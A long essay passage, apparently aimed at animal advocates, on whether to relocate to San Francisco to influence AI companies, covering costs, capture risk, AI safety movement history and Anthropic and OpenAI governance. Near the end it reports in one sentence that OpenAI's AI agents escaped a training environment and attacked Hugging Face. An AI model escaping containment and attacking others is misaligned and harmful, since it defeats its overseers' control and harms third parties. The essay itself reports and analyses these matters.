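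NunoSempere chose a more extreme version of matthes's plan. He moved to Paraguay, where taxes are very low, saved 80 to 90% of what he earned, and used some of the savings to start a forecasting group called Sentinel. He spends part of the summer in the United States or Europe. He admits that he might have achieved more by living in America and getting to know donors, but when he visited he felt people were evaluating him rather than welcoming him. Visits in general have this drawback, because someone in town for ten days can't wait until she knows people before asking for things, as a resident can.

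Another commenter, Jo, has moved back and forth between large hubs and a city with only two other effective altruists. Jo thinks anyone who can afford a few conferences a year and makes an effort online can get most of the benefit of a hub's network. People who have lived both ways disagree, and none of them can know what they would have done elsewhere. Perhaps the best argument for visiting is that an advocate who spends a month in San Francisco and meets nobody useful has still learned something, at a small fraction of the cost of moving.

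Other replies addressed the cost of living. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it is usually small compared with the gains in productivity and information, though he added that he wasn't justifying this view. In Austin Chen's simple model, a person can cut her expenses by at most 100% but can multiply her earnings or impact by ten or more. He is right that such gains are possible, but his model doesn't account for how likely they are. If one mover in a hundred becomes ten times as effective and the rest stay the same, the average gain is 9%.

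Buonanno argues that most people can also earn and save more in an expensive city, and influence richer people there. This is plausible for a software engineer, but an investigator on a fixed charity salary would have less to live on. Buonanno accepts that the argument often fails for people in low-paid fields.

In the same comment, Chen, who runs a building for advocates in San Francisco, advises people to move to the boomtown for their field: San Francisco for AI, Berkeley or London for AI safety, Washington for governance, and New York for finance. He doesn't list a city for animal advocacy. His advice is close to the 2022 view that each cause has its own best city.

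### What the move would cost

While staying in San Francisco, Jo estimated that living there cost about $1,100 a month more than living outside a hub in Europe. More than half of the difference was a shared office membership. Jo slept in a very cheap shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office.

At that rate, each person who moves costs an extra $13,200 a year. A hundred people would cost $1.32 million, or 0.4% of the $300 million that Weinstock says the animal movement spends. If all 2,000 of the movement's members moved, they would cost $26.4 million, or 8.8%.

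San Francisco's rents would make a long stay expensive. CRE Daily's *San Francisco Rents Surge as AI Boom Triggers Bidding Wars* (2026) puts the city's average asking rent in July at $3,864 a month, more than double the national average. Someone who had been paying the national average would need over $1,900 more each month. For people who own a cheap home or live with relatives, the whole rent could be an extra cost, and Insurance Journal's *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (2026) reports that the median for a one-bedroom flat has passed $4,000 for the first time.

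| Extra cost per person | Per year | 100 movers | 2,000 movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 a month (Jo's frugal stay) | $13,200 | $1.3 million (0.4% of budget) | $26.4 million (8.8%) |
| $1,932 a month (average rent, less the national average) | $23,184 | $2.3 million (0.8%) | $46.4 million (15.5%) |
| $4,000 a month (the whole rent of a one-bedroom flat) | $48,000 | $4.8 million (1.6%) | $96 million (32%) |

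The lower two rows include only rent. Zumper's *What is the cost of living in San Francisco* (2026) puts utilities there 46% above the American average and transport 43% above.

The percentages for 2,000 movers also show how much more effective each mover would have to become to justify the extra costs. The movement spends $150,000 a year per member, so if it paid them, the required gain would be about 9% for a frugal mover and 32% for one with her own one-bedroom flat. Stein-Perlman's view that the cost is small seems reasonable for the frugal mover, but it needs an argument for the one with her own flat.

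The figures may also go out of date quickly. CRE Daily reports that asking rents rose 14% between March and July. Someone who read Weinstock's essay in April and took three months to move would have found the average flat about $475 a month more expensive than in March. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) gives a lower overall median of $3,446 for June, but it also shows rents rising 16.9% in a year when they fell slightly across the country. Finding a flat also takes time. In Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026), a man looking for one says he arrived at a viewing two minutes after it opened and found ten people there.

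### The work left behind

Rent is probably the smaller part of the cost of moving. If each person loses three months of work to visas, packing and settling in, then at $150,000 a year they lose $37,500 of work. A hundred movers would lose $3.75 million of work, and 2,000 would lose $75 million, a quarter of the movement's annual budget. This loss happens only once, and a well-organised person might lose much less. The larger loss is the work people can do only where they used to live, which stops for as long as they are away.

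The number of movers matters because a movement can choose its first hundred carefully. It can send people who already work remotely, people between jobs, and fundraisers whose donors are in California. Their old work continues, or somebody else takes it over. Henry Stanley, another commenter on matthes's post, doubts that many people have a job they can do from anywhere, but a movement of 2,000 needs only one in twenty to find a hundred movers.

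If 2,000 people move, the movement can no longer choose whom to send. The investigator who films inside farms in Poland has to go, as does the lobbyist who knows the agriculture officials in Brussels, and nobody remains to replace them. The movement therefore gives up more per mover as more people go, even if rent stays the same. The local groups that bring in new members would also close, so the movement would have to find nearly all its recruits in one city.

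A small number of movers can still do a lot of damage if they all come from one place. If two of the five people who talk to French policymakers about AI left for San Francisco, France would lose 40% of that work. Two people leaving a crowded office in London might make no noticeable difference. Before moving, an advocate would do better to ask who will take over her job than how many others are going.

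### Who can move

For many advocates, the choice depends mainly on immigration law. Weinstock himself says it is "hard to be here as an immigrant". A foreigner can usually attend a conference without a work visa but needs one to take a job, so a visit is the only realistic option for some people.

Washington is in some ways more closed to foreigners than San Francisco. Most White House jobs and many in federal agencies require a security clearance. 80,000 Hours warns that a clearance can take more than a year and that some foreign ties make it harder to get. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation hires only US citizens, even for its San Francisco office. An Australian who wants to influence the American government can still work for a think tank or a campaign group, but she may have a better chance with her own government, whose officials have more reason to listen to her.

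Family ties keep many others where they are. The commenter who warned MIRI about hiring thought that people with working partners would be the most reluctant to follow it to a small town, because their partners would need jobs too. San Francisco has many more employers than Bellingham, but it is a hard place to raise children on a charity salary. According to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Out of Reach* (2026), someone in the San Francisco area has to earn $69.31 an hour to afford a modest two-bedroom home. For a full-time worker that is about $144,000 a year, nearly all of the $150,000 that the animal movement spends per member on everything. Jo, who is happy living frugally, thinks that the advice not to live in a hub matters most for people who want to start a family.

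Some people don't mention their reservations about moving. In the MIRI discussion, someone who was part of the planned move disclosed that they had severe seasonal depression and a roughly 40% chance of giving up after a year or two near Seattle. They had been "keeping quiet about it" to avoid complicating the decision for everyone else. An organisation that asks its staff whether they would move may therefore get more agreement than it should rely on.

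The easiest people to move are young, single and either American or already have a visa. Many of the leaders Weinstock also wants to move will have partners, children and staff who depend on them. If the first group moves and the leaders stay, San Francisco will have plenty of advocates to attend social events but fewer who can decide what a movement does.

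## The case for keeping a distance from the companies

Some advocates who could easily move to San Francisco think it would be a mistake. They expect that people who live among AI staff, share friends with them and hope for jobs or money from them will become slow to criticise the companies. Weinstock wants advocates to befriend engineers so that the engineers pick up some of the advocates' concerns. But friends influence each other, and the engineers have more money and prestige, so the advocates may change more than the engineers do.

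People in AI safety have complained for years about the companies' soft power over their movement in the Bay Area, which they say outsiders underestimate. Many newcomers hope to work at one of the companies eventually, and they expect a reputation as a critic to rule that out. Most of the harsh criticism therefore comes from people who have given up on such a job. When groups took their case to politicians and the public, others in the movement called them unserious or untrustworthy. Some of these doubts were genuine, but the people who complain suspect that the doubts grew when a group openly criticised the companies.

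A related complaint is that a movement with private access neglects everyone else. As Transformer tells it, AI safety advocates spent years talking to researchers, executives and the policymakers they knew, and saw little point in explaining themselves to the public. They reasonably feared that publicity about very powerful AI would start a race to build it. But in a survey of 17 prominent people in AI safety, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said the field put too much weight on fundraising and back-room deals, which can look to an outsider like a bid for power. Meanwhile, the industry has organised through groups such as Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees that has reported raising more than $75 million from investors and AI executives, among others. The risk of human extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll.

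### How a critic goes quiet

Capture can happen in at least three ways, and living somewhere else would not prevent all of them.

A critic who depends on a company's goodwill keeps her opinions but stops voicing them, because the company could withdraw an invitation, a grant or a job offer. If this is common, we would expect critics to be harsher in private, when they can stay anonymous, and once they no longer need anything from the company.

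A movement loses critics when its members take jobs at AI companies, even if none of them changes her mind. If a campaign group's best researcher goes to Anthropic, the group has to continue without her. Evidence of this effect would be a count of the people who left and an account of how their former groups fared.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect, because the people who hold them don't feel any pressure. Colleagues who have lunch together every day come to agree about what is realistic, and may start to see a proposal to halt AI development as naive. Showing that the city caused this would require comparing people who live in different places but have similar knowledge and no financial stake, preferably before and after a move. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

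Living far from the AI companies mainly protects advocates from absorbing the assumptions of people who work there. It does less to prevent financial dependence or recruitment. A London charity that relies on donations from Anthropic's staff needs their goodwill as much as a San Francisco charity would, and Anthropic can hire a researcher from Sheffield. Campaigners who worry about dependence would do better to find other donors than to avoid San Francisco.

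The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed all three dangers when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He accepted that Anthropic might be taking too much of the movement's talent, which could lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to speak out against the company. He also worried that his salary and shares would affect his judgement, that the company might be an echo chamber, and that people would take his move as an endorsement. He went anyway, mostly because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere.

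Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. He also said that being unable to write publicly as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. An advocate who merely moves to the city has no contract to negotiate and may never think of setting such a test. Carlsmith already had a public reputation and well-developed views when he took these precautions, and a 23-year-old who arrives hoping for her first job has less to bargain with.

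### Two decades around the Bay

The AI safety movement in the Bay Area is the obvious case for testing these worries, since Weinstock uses it as his model and his opponents cite it as a warning.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, moved to the Bay Area in 2005 to stay in better contact with donors and to find staff and collaborators, according to an announcement that Ruby quotes. The AI companies came later; OpenAI was founded ten years after the move.

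Other organisations followed. The charity evaluator GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy later emerged, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in 2013. 80,000 Hours came in 2016 and 2017 and left for Britain in 2019. In August 2021 a team called Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley for effective altruists, rationalists and people working on threats to humanity's survival. Between 500 and 600 people used it at some point, and it cost about $70,000 a month in rent and $35,000 in food and drink. Lightcone closed it in March 2023 and turned to Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley that now hosts conferences. AI safety researchers could also work at Constellation, another shared office in the city. Mox opened in San Francisco only in 2025, nine years after OpenAI was founded and about four years after Anthropic was.

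The movement's closest contact with a company in these years was between people who lived together. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky went to work in 2025.

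If living near AI researchers ever makes a difference, it should have made one in the house Dario Amodei shared. The people in it got money, a board seat and, eventually, jobs. But people tend to choose housemates who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell whether they became allies by living together or lived together because they were already allies. Either way, few advocates who move to Mission Bay can expect to live with someone like Amodei.

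Some evidence suggests that life in the hub changed people even before the companies became so rich. A 2017 remark that Ruby collected describes enthusiastic people who moved to Berkeley, went quiet on social media and seemed different six months later. The writer didn't know why. Another, more cheerful contributor observed that conversations in person were far ahead of anything published. This gave residents an advantage, but people elsewhere couldn't check their reasoning.

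Outsiders found the AI safety movement odd. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares academics' suspicion of it to how people react to someone trying "to recruit you to their religion". This shows that the movement was insular, but it doesn't show that the companies made it so, because its members already shared strong views when they had no companies to please.

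### What the movement gained

The clearest gain is that many people who worry about AI now work at the companies building it. Carlsmith argues that they can do things there that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of risk and supporting good regulation.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. She also quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now.

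The statement is decent evidence for working inside the companies, because politicians can't easily dismiss a request from the people who build AI as ignorance. It is weaker evidence for living near the companies, because the signatories' influence came from their jobs. The list also hints that employees depend on their companies' goodwill. In an early copy, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, although Amodei and several other Anthropic founders had signed openly. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists, but others presumably thought that even a statement their bosses supported could harm them.

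Ideas and money from the movement also clearly played a part in Anthropic's founding. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. Its first large investment round raised $124 million, some of it from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. Tallinn has said, however, that the founders could have set up the company just as easily without the movement's money.

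The hub's role is less clear. When Lightcone's organisers explained why they were closing their Berkeley office, one of them worried about the movement's involvement in founding the leading AI companies. A commenter asked how the office itself had contributed, since people there seemed to think it was bad to speed up AI. The office also didn't bring Anthropic's founders together, since the company announced its first funding round in May 2021, three months before the office opened.

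Company safety policies are the best case for being near the companies, but a good policy idea can also spread through published documents, even if the people who first develop it benefit from working together in person. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause work on more powerful models if the company couldn't yet make them safe enough. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the Berkeley group now called METR, for helping to develop the commitments. Staff at the two organisations could meet whenever they liked, which may well have made the work faster. Google DeepMind, in London, published a similar policy the following year.

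### What the movement helped to build

The same history looks much worse to people who think the race to build advanced AI is a disaster, because ideas and contacts from the movement helped start it. Two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that the Singularity Institute held in San Francisco in 2010. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than people could destroy them, and Transformer reports that the book was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, thinks that if we learned that people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, most of us would suspect that something had gone wrong.

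Hardly any of this required the movement's members to live near the companies. DeepMind's founders were visiting from London, and Bostrom reached his readers through a book. If the movement made the race worse, it did so mostly by persuading ambitious people that very powerful AI was possible and important, and it might have done the same if it had stayed in Oxford.

The Lightcone offices probably helped supply the companies with staff. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces the organisers' internal messages from January 2023 about why they wanted to close the offices. In the discussion that followed, one organiser said that a huge part of what the offices did was to get people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic and support them in various ways. The organiser considered both companies central to a very harmful arms race. This is unusually good evidence that members of the movement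 took jobs at the companies, because it comes from someone who helped run the offices and had reason to think well of them. It doesn't show how many of those members would have applied if they had been based elsewhere.

Whether the recruits did harm depends on what the companies would have been like without them, which nobody can determine from where people lived. Some critics argue that a new company competing to build better models could only make everyone hurry, even if it tried to be safe, and that no amount of safety research by Anthropic can make up for that. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

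### Weaker promises and a public attack

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that the company cited competition and the lack of federal regulation. Foxxe Labs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes Anthropic's argument that the world could become less safe if it paused while "less careful actors plowed ahead".

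On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity that does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI, organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the charity's three charges: that Anthropic warns the public about AI that builds better AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its own safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

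The signatories included AI safety researchers, campaigners for open-source software and accelerationists, who want people to build AI as fast as possible. Among them were the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Less than a week later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the total at more than 1,000. People who disagree about AI can still agree about Anthropic, but an accelerationist who objects to a company's "safety branding" may mean nearly the opposite of what a safety researcher means.

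Anthropic has a reasonable answer to the charge about pausing. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, it may fall behind without making anyone safer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), Amodei has said that AI is progressing too fast and has called for regulation to make the leading companies slow down. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But this answer is very convenient for Anthropic, because it lets the company keep building until governments act. A promise to pause unilaterally was valuable mainly because it would have applied when no other company was willing to stop.

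The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who often writes about the company, discusses a leaked draft of its AI bill. He found the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it would be better than no federal law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws. He credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but he still considers that culture inadequate.

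Having many friends of the movement on Anthropic's staff was not enough to keep the promise in place. This is discouraging for animal advocates, because a company would presumably give up a commitment to chickens more readily than a commitment to its own central purpose. But it doesn't show that the people who lived near Anthropic failed to restrain it because they lived there, since competition would have put pressure on the promise wherever advocates lived.

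The statement also counts against the simplest version of the worry, that being near the companies quiets their critics. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are based nearby. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) has a San Francisco dateline. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has lived near AI researchers for years. He signed the statement and published his own attack the next day. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argued that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He also called the company's public communications "slimy".

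Soares doesn't need a job at Anthropic, though, and neither do the five current or retired Harvard professors listed prominently on the statement. If dependence on the companies' goodwill is the real problem, these are the people who should speak freely. What employees have said on leaving also fits this explanation. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, quit Anthropic in February 2026 and said that its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

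Sharma and Coxon may have held these views for a long time and felt free to express them only when they left, or they may have left as soon as they reached them. Former employees have sometimes had a legal reason for silence as well. Some of Anthropic's severance agreements included promises not to disparage the company, which apply wherever the former employee lives. Anthropic later said it wouldn't enforce those promises against people raising safety concerns.

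In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) gives one of the few first-hand accounts of how San Francisco affects people's thinking. He returned to the Bay Area three years after working at Anthropic and fled after two weeks. He writes that the mixture of fear and greed that had paralysed him at the company was now everywhere, and that people there were "not thinking clearly". Another safety advocate found it easier to criticise the companies after spending time with people in London and Washington, but suspected that somebody who started in those cities might have the same experience after moving to the Bay Area. Perhaps any change of city makes people notice what their friends take for granted, in which case advocates should travel more, wherever they live.

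### Do the two groups actually mix?

Both Weinstock and the people who fear capture assume that advocates who live in the Bay Area will spend a lot of time with AI staff. But one commenter on Chris Leong's prize essay reported that the scene is rather fractured, with staff at some companies seeing each other but Anthropic's and OpenAI's employees not mixing much with other people. The commenter blamed this partly on safety advocates who are openly hostile to anyone who works at the companies, and thought their hostility was wrong and did nothing for safety.

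This is only one person's impression. If it is accurate, some campaigners never meet the companies' engineers and others insult them at parties, so neither group is likely to win over the other. Friendship between advocates and company staff would then explain less of what the movement has done than either side supposes. The movement's successes and compromises would have come mainly from the people it sent to work at the companies and the money its donors invested in them.

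### Insiders and outsiders

A common reply to the fear of capture is that a movement can divide the work. Some members take jobs or make friends at the companies, while others stay outside and put pressure on the companies. Carlsmith wants some people to find ways of restraining AI development and others to learn how to make AI safe, since a pause would be useful mostly for giving researchers time. He thinks some of the people working on restraint could be company employees.

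The AI safety movement has drifted into an arrangement like this. In February 2026 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley offices. For decades, their circle had treated the general public as a distraction. In July the insiders asked Washington for ways to slow AI, and in November the outsiders attacked the company that employed the largest group of those insiders. The two efforts may have helped each other, because a politician who hears from Anthropic's staff that the danger is serious, and from Soares that Anthropic can't be trusted to deal with it, has two reasons to regulate.

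A movement needs some people inside the companies, so that those who care least about safety aren't the only ones left there, and some outside to check independently what the companies say. But it is difficult for either group to keep its reputation separate from the other's.

Activists outside the companies can quickly make things harder for advocates trying to build relationships inside them. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in an online forum run by PauseAI. The group condemned the attack and all violence, and the messages are hardly a reason to hold it responsible. But an OpenAI engineer may be less willing to have dinner with anyone who talks about AI and extinction after reading about the attack. The Center for AI Safety had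 earlier faced a similar but smaller problem. It hired John Sherman to communicate with the public and parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the movement's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He worries that a badly run popular campaign could lose both.

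Because so many safety researchers work for AI companies, it is also easy to portray the whole cause as a marketing trick, or as a scheme to have governments ban smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. This is a good answer, and it also suggests that living near the companies isn't what makes people worry about AI. But campaigners who have to start every meeting with it have less time to make their own case.

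A former Biden administration official said that Silicon Valley considers effective altruists nearly as far left as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Most outsiders don't distinguish effective altruists from AI safety people.

Animal advocates could try to plan the division from the start by sending a few friendly researchers to San Francisco and keeping their most confrontational campaigners elsewhere, in separate organisations with separate donors. The campaigners would keep their independence, and the researchers could truthfully say that they had no part in the campaigns. But the movement is small, and an engineer who looked up one of the researchers would soon find out which campaigners they had worked with.

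## How much of the power over frontier AI sits in San Francisco

Advocates agree that the AI companies in San Francisco are very powerful, whether they want to befriend the companies' staff or keep away from them. But "power" can mean at least three things here. Control is the ability to decide how a model works, what it treats as good or bad, and who may use it. Wealth is the money owned by the companies, their staff and their investors. Cultural influence is the ability to change what people elsewhere believe and want. A city could have a lot of one and little of the others. A campaigner who hopes that AI models will take animals seriously mainly needs to reach people with control, while a fundraiser can succeed by reaching people who have only wealth.

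### The companies and their staff

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two of these three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their head offices in San Francisco.

Anthropic has grown quickly in San Francisco. In 2023 it had a team of 160 in a 17,000-square-foot building, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). It now has nearly a million square feet in the Financial District. It had about 5,300 employees in late September 2026, up from 940 at the end of 2024.

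Some of those 5,300 people work in New York or abroad. Even if they all lived in San Francisco, they would be only about one in 150 of its 800,000 residents. Most Anthropic employees also don't decide how the company's Claude models behave. Weinstock advises advocates to befriend the people of the city, but an advocate who wants to reach those who do decide has to look for them rather than make friends at random.

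The growth also means that at least four in five of Anthropic's staff joined after 2024. People who are new to a job, and often to the city, may be glad to meet somebody outside work. But in the time it takes an advocate to befriend one engineer and change her mind about the treatment of chickens, the company may hire several more people who have never thought about it.

The computers that train the models are mostly outside San Francisco. Companies build data centres where they can get land and electricity, and one of OpenAI's main sites is in Abilene, Texas. Engineers operate the machines remotely, so their location makes little difference to who decides what a model values. But it gives some power to the people who live near the data centres and to the companies that supply them.

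### The money

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 is the best recent measure of the wealth involved. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading.

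In May the company had been worth $965 billion, after a funding round that raised $65 billion, more than the $58 billion of venture capital invested in all of Europe in 2025. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that rounds of $100 million or more accounted for that share in the first six months of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (PYMNTS, 2026) credits the two companies with a record year for investment in the state.

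Investment figures like these can mislead, because analysts usually assign money to the location of a company's head office even if the company spends it elsewhere, as Anthropic will with most of its money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has committed roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after 30 September, which is 60% of what the company expects to keep from the two share sales.

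Much of the ownership is also outside San Francisco. Amazon, based in Seattle, owns 14.6% of Anthropic, and Google, based in Mountain View, owns 13.4%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, their combined stake is worth about $420 billion. The wealth that stays in San Francisco belongs mostly to founders and staff, and a movement would still have to persuade them to donate it.

Office leases give a more local measure. AI companies occupy a tenth of San Francisco's office market, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market* (2026). Dina's *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (2026) reports that AI companies account for 46% of American technology companies' demand for office space, and that a single San Francisco district has a quarter of that demand. Yet nearly 30% of the city's offices were empty in the spring, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads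 nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026).

### The city's culture and the companies' culture

Cultural influence is much harder to measure, and Weinstock and Leong both rely on it. They expect the attitudes of people in San Francisco to influence the companies' products. If this happened easily, the companies would already be more cautious, because many people in the city dislike what the companies do.

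An essay in Arena Magazine describes protesters who blocked Google's staff buses over rising house prices, and vandals who beat and burned driverless cars. The writer, who admires the technology industry, thinks this hostility makes founders want to fight back. This is only one enthusiast's view, and engineers may respond differently to a friend's concern than to strangers' contempt, but it is a reason to doubt that they absorb whatever their neighbours believe. Their social life seems to centre on group houses, hackathons and reading groups within the city, and an advocate would have to join these to have much effect.

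The companies also influence culture in the other direction, from a few offices to everyone who uses their models. This influence doesn't depend on what most San Franciscans think, and it gives ordinary residents no more say over Claude or ChatGPT than people in Manchester have.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of those it affects and its stated purpose. That purpose, to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, doesn't mention animals.

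Several groups have formal powers over the company:

| Group | Formal power | Where its members work |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of seven directors | Mainly the San Francisco head office |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors | Two trustees at organisations in or near Boston, two in Washington |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Anywhere |
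| Amazon and Google | No general vote | Seattle and Mountain View |
| Employees | Votes on a few limited matters | San Francisco, New York and other offices |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who are supposed to hold it to its purpose. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists its four members. Stubbs is at Harvard. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity headquartered in Boston. Richard Fontaine runs a security think tank in Washington, and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, is at the Brookings Institution there. The trustees may not live near their employers, but an advocate hoping to meet one would probably have better luck in Washington than in San Francisco.

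The trustees choose their own successors. They are formally independent of management, though people move between the Trust and management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive.

The Trust's power over the board has some gaps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the company's rules at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He could therefore have won most votes that split the board along those lines.

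In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it after that. He also thinks the trustees were chosen for their skill at governing organisations rather than their knowledge of AI safety. If he is right about the employees, they have a formal power that few staff of large companies have. But they can use it only if the founders agree, so it would help an advocate only when Anthropic's founders and staff both wanted something the trustees opposed.

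None of these groups is likely to discuss how Claude should answer a question about battery cages. Employees such as Joe Carlsmith draft that kind of guidance, and executives can accept or reject it. If one of these employees persuades her team that Claude should mention the hens' welfare when somebody asks for the cheapest eggs, the trustees may never hear of it unless customers object. If a supermarket complains, an executive will probably decide what to do. The board could overrule that decision, though it would be unusual for a board to consider something so minor. Weinstock's premise is strongest for small decisions about a model's values, since the people who make them mostly work in or near San Francisco.

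Deciding whether to release a dangerous model is different, and the board might well take that up. Its safety and risk committee had two members in October, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. They were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis from Basel in Switzerland, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House. The Trust can also stop some important decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation from *The Wall Street Journal*. The full terms were still secret just before the filing.

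Anthropic's executives and board decide how to spend its profits, but they have already committed much of its income through contracts with suppliers. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a fund for charities and possibly for people harmed by AI. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth about $75 billion, or 250 times what the animal movement spends in a year.

### Who decides at OpenAI

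The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI. It owns about 26% of the company and has a special share that lets it control the board even if it sells that stake (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). The charity's independence is questionable, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, argues that these nine can't put the charity's mission first while also trying to raise the company's value.

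The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee is supposed to be able to stop the company from releasing a model, and that its members are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when deciding. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

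In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano, once a housemate of Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, later worked on AI for the federal government. His career shows where many years around these companies can lead, but OpenAI presumably wanted him more for his technical knowledge and government experience than for his old friendships.

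A legal deadline and a scandal probably did more to create the vacancy than anyone's social ties did. *OpenAI Report Card* explains that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation had until late October to add a director who didn't sit on the company's board. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

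The committee may be weaker in practice than on paper. The critics doubt that it has enough staff to supervise a company of OpenAI's size, and they say OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Its part-time directors rely on employees to tell them what is going wrong, which gives employees some influence over releases even though they have no vote.

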